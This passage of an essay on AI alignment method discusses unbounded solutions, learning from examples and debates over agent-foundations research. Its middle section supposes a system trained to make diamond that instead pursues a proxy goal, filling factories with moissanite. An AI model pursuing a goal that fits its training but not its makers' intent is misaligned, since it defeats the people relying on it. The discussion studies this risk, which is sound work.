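An unbounded solution can also leave out the difficulty that people wanted to understand. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent wants to build a successor that keeps the agent's goals. With unlimited computing, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and approve it if all went well. But the agent would have to be larger than the successor to do this, so it could never approve one as large as itself. Yudkowsky sees a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign of such omissions. The remedy is to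 add the missing difficulty as a requirement. In this example, the agent must be able to trust a successor whose exact actions it can't predict.

He also acknowledges that nobody can run the code for an unbounded solution, so mistakes like the one in the early-Earth plan's formula are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Learning from examples

In 2012 a neural network trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs won ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. Its makers had no definition of a cat that they could have programmed. Language models likewise learned to hold useful conversations before anyone could define a good reply. These cases look like counterexamples to the inference, because people solved the problems without first understanding them clearly.

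Neural networks that recognize cats can't be counterexamples to the claim that unlimited computers can solve every problem real ones can. A network is a program, so an unlimited computer could run it too. The limited version of Solomonoff's forecaster also already solves the problem with unlimited computing. Given enough labelled photographs, it would predict the next label, and its programmer wouldn't need to know what a cat is.

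But if learning from examples counts as an unbounded solution, then having one doesn't show that people understand the task. The makers of the network couldn't have defined a cat any better afterwards than before. So the inference is too strong if "confused" means unable to define the answer. It is more plausible if "confused" means having neither a definition nor any procedure, including learning, that would produce the right results.

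Rewarding a network for producing diamond would not reliably solve the diamond problem, because many goals would fit the same training. Somebody with a Jupiter-sized computer could train the network in thousands of simulated laboratories, but if every hard, sparkling stone in them was diamond, the network might learn to make hard, sparkling stones. In the real world, it might then fill its factories with moissanite, a similar-looking crystal of silicon and carbon. The computer's owner could add moissanite to the training, but there may be other substitutes she has never heard of.

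Image recognition mostly avoids this, because the network only has to label photographs much like the ones it learned from. When researchers search instead for the image that a network rates as most typical of some object, they often get a pattern that no person would recognize. So learning from examples can work well for recognizing things but poorly for a machine that tries to make as many of them as possible. Chess programs can combine learning with search fairly safely because the rules still determine who has won. The strongest ones now estimate positions with a network instead of a formula like Shannon's, and still search a tree of moves.

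### What supporters and critics now think of the method

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, defended research without experiments in *Agent foundations* (2025). He wants to understand powerful agents that don't exist yet, and he doesn't think existing AI models show the behaviour he is studying. He believes people already have the information they need and only have to understand it. He takes the theory of computation as his example. He doubts that Turing needed any experiments for his 1936 paper, and points out that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

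A commenter from outside the field rejected nearly all of this. The critic argued that experiments show whether mathematics describes anything real, that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people remember exceptions such as Turing's because they are rare. Humans and current AI models are both available to study, so the critic asked why a theory that explains neither should apply to the first very powerful AI systems. Another commenter replied that much of science, including Einstein's work on relativity, started from pure thought, and that most experiments don't lead to anything useful either. The critic answered that those theories succeeded only after scientists had tested and corrected them.

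A similar disagreement appears in the discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment. One participant thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and would rather study human intelligence more closely. Another asked whether people before Newton would have thought the same about motion. It is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet, although the second participant admitted that some subjects do stay messy. A third argued that only a few people have seriously tried to find such a theory, while far more effort has gone into making neural networks work.

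Some of the doubts come from within the field. One participant, whom a paper in the field credits with an early result, wrote that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems that companies are building now. He called it "only" a very enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserves funding.

The critics seem right that a proof about an idealized agent is weak evidence about a real one until somebody checks the assumptions. But this is mainly an objection to relying on unbounded solutions. It is a much weaker objection to the observation that nobody has such a solution for the diamond problem, since we don't need an experiment to notice that a program is missing a part. Experiments could show whether the missing part matters in practice. For example, researchers could train a system to value something in a simple simulated world,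 let it discover that the objects there have smaller parts, and see whether it still pursues the same thing.
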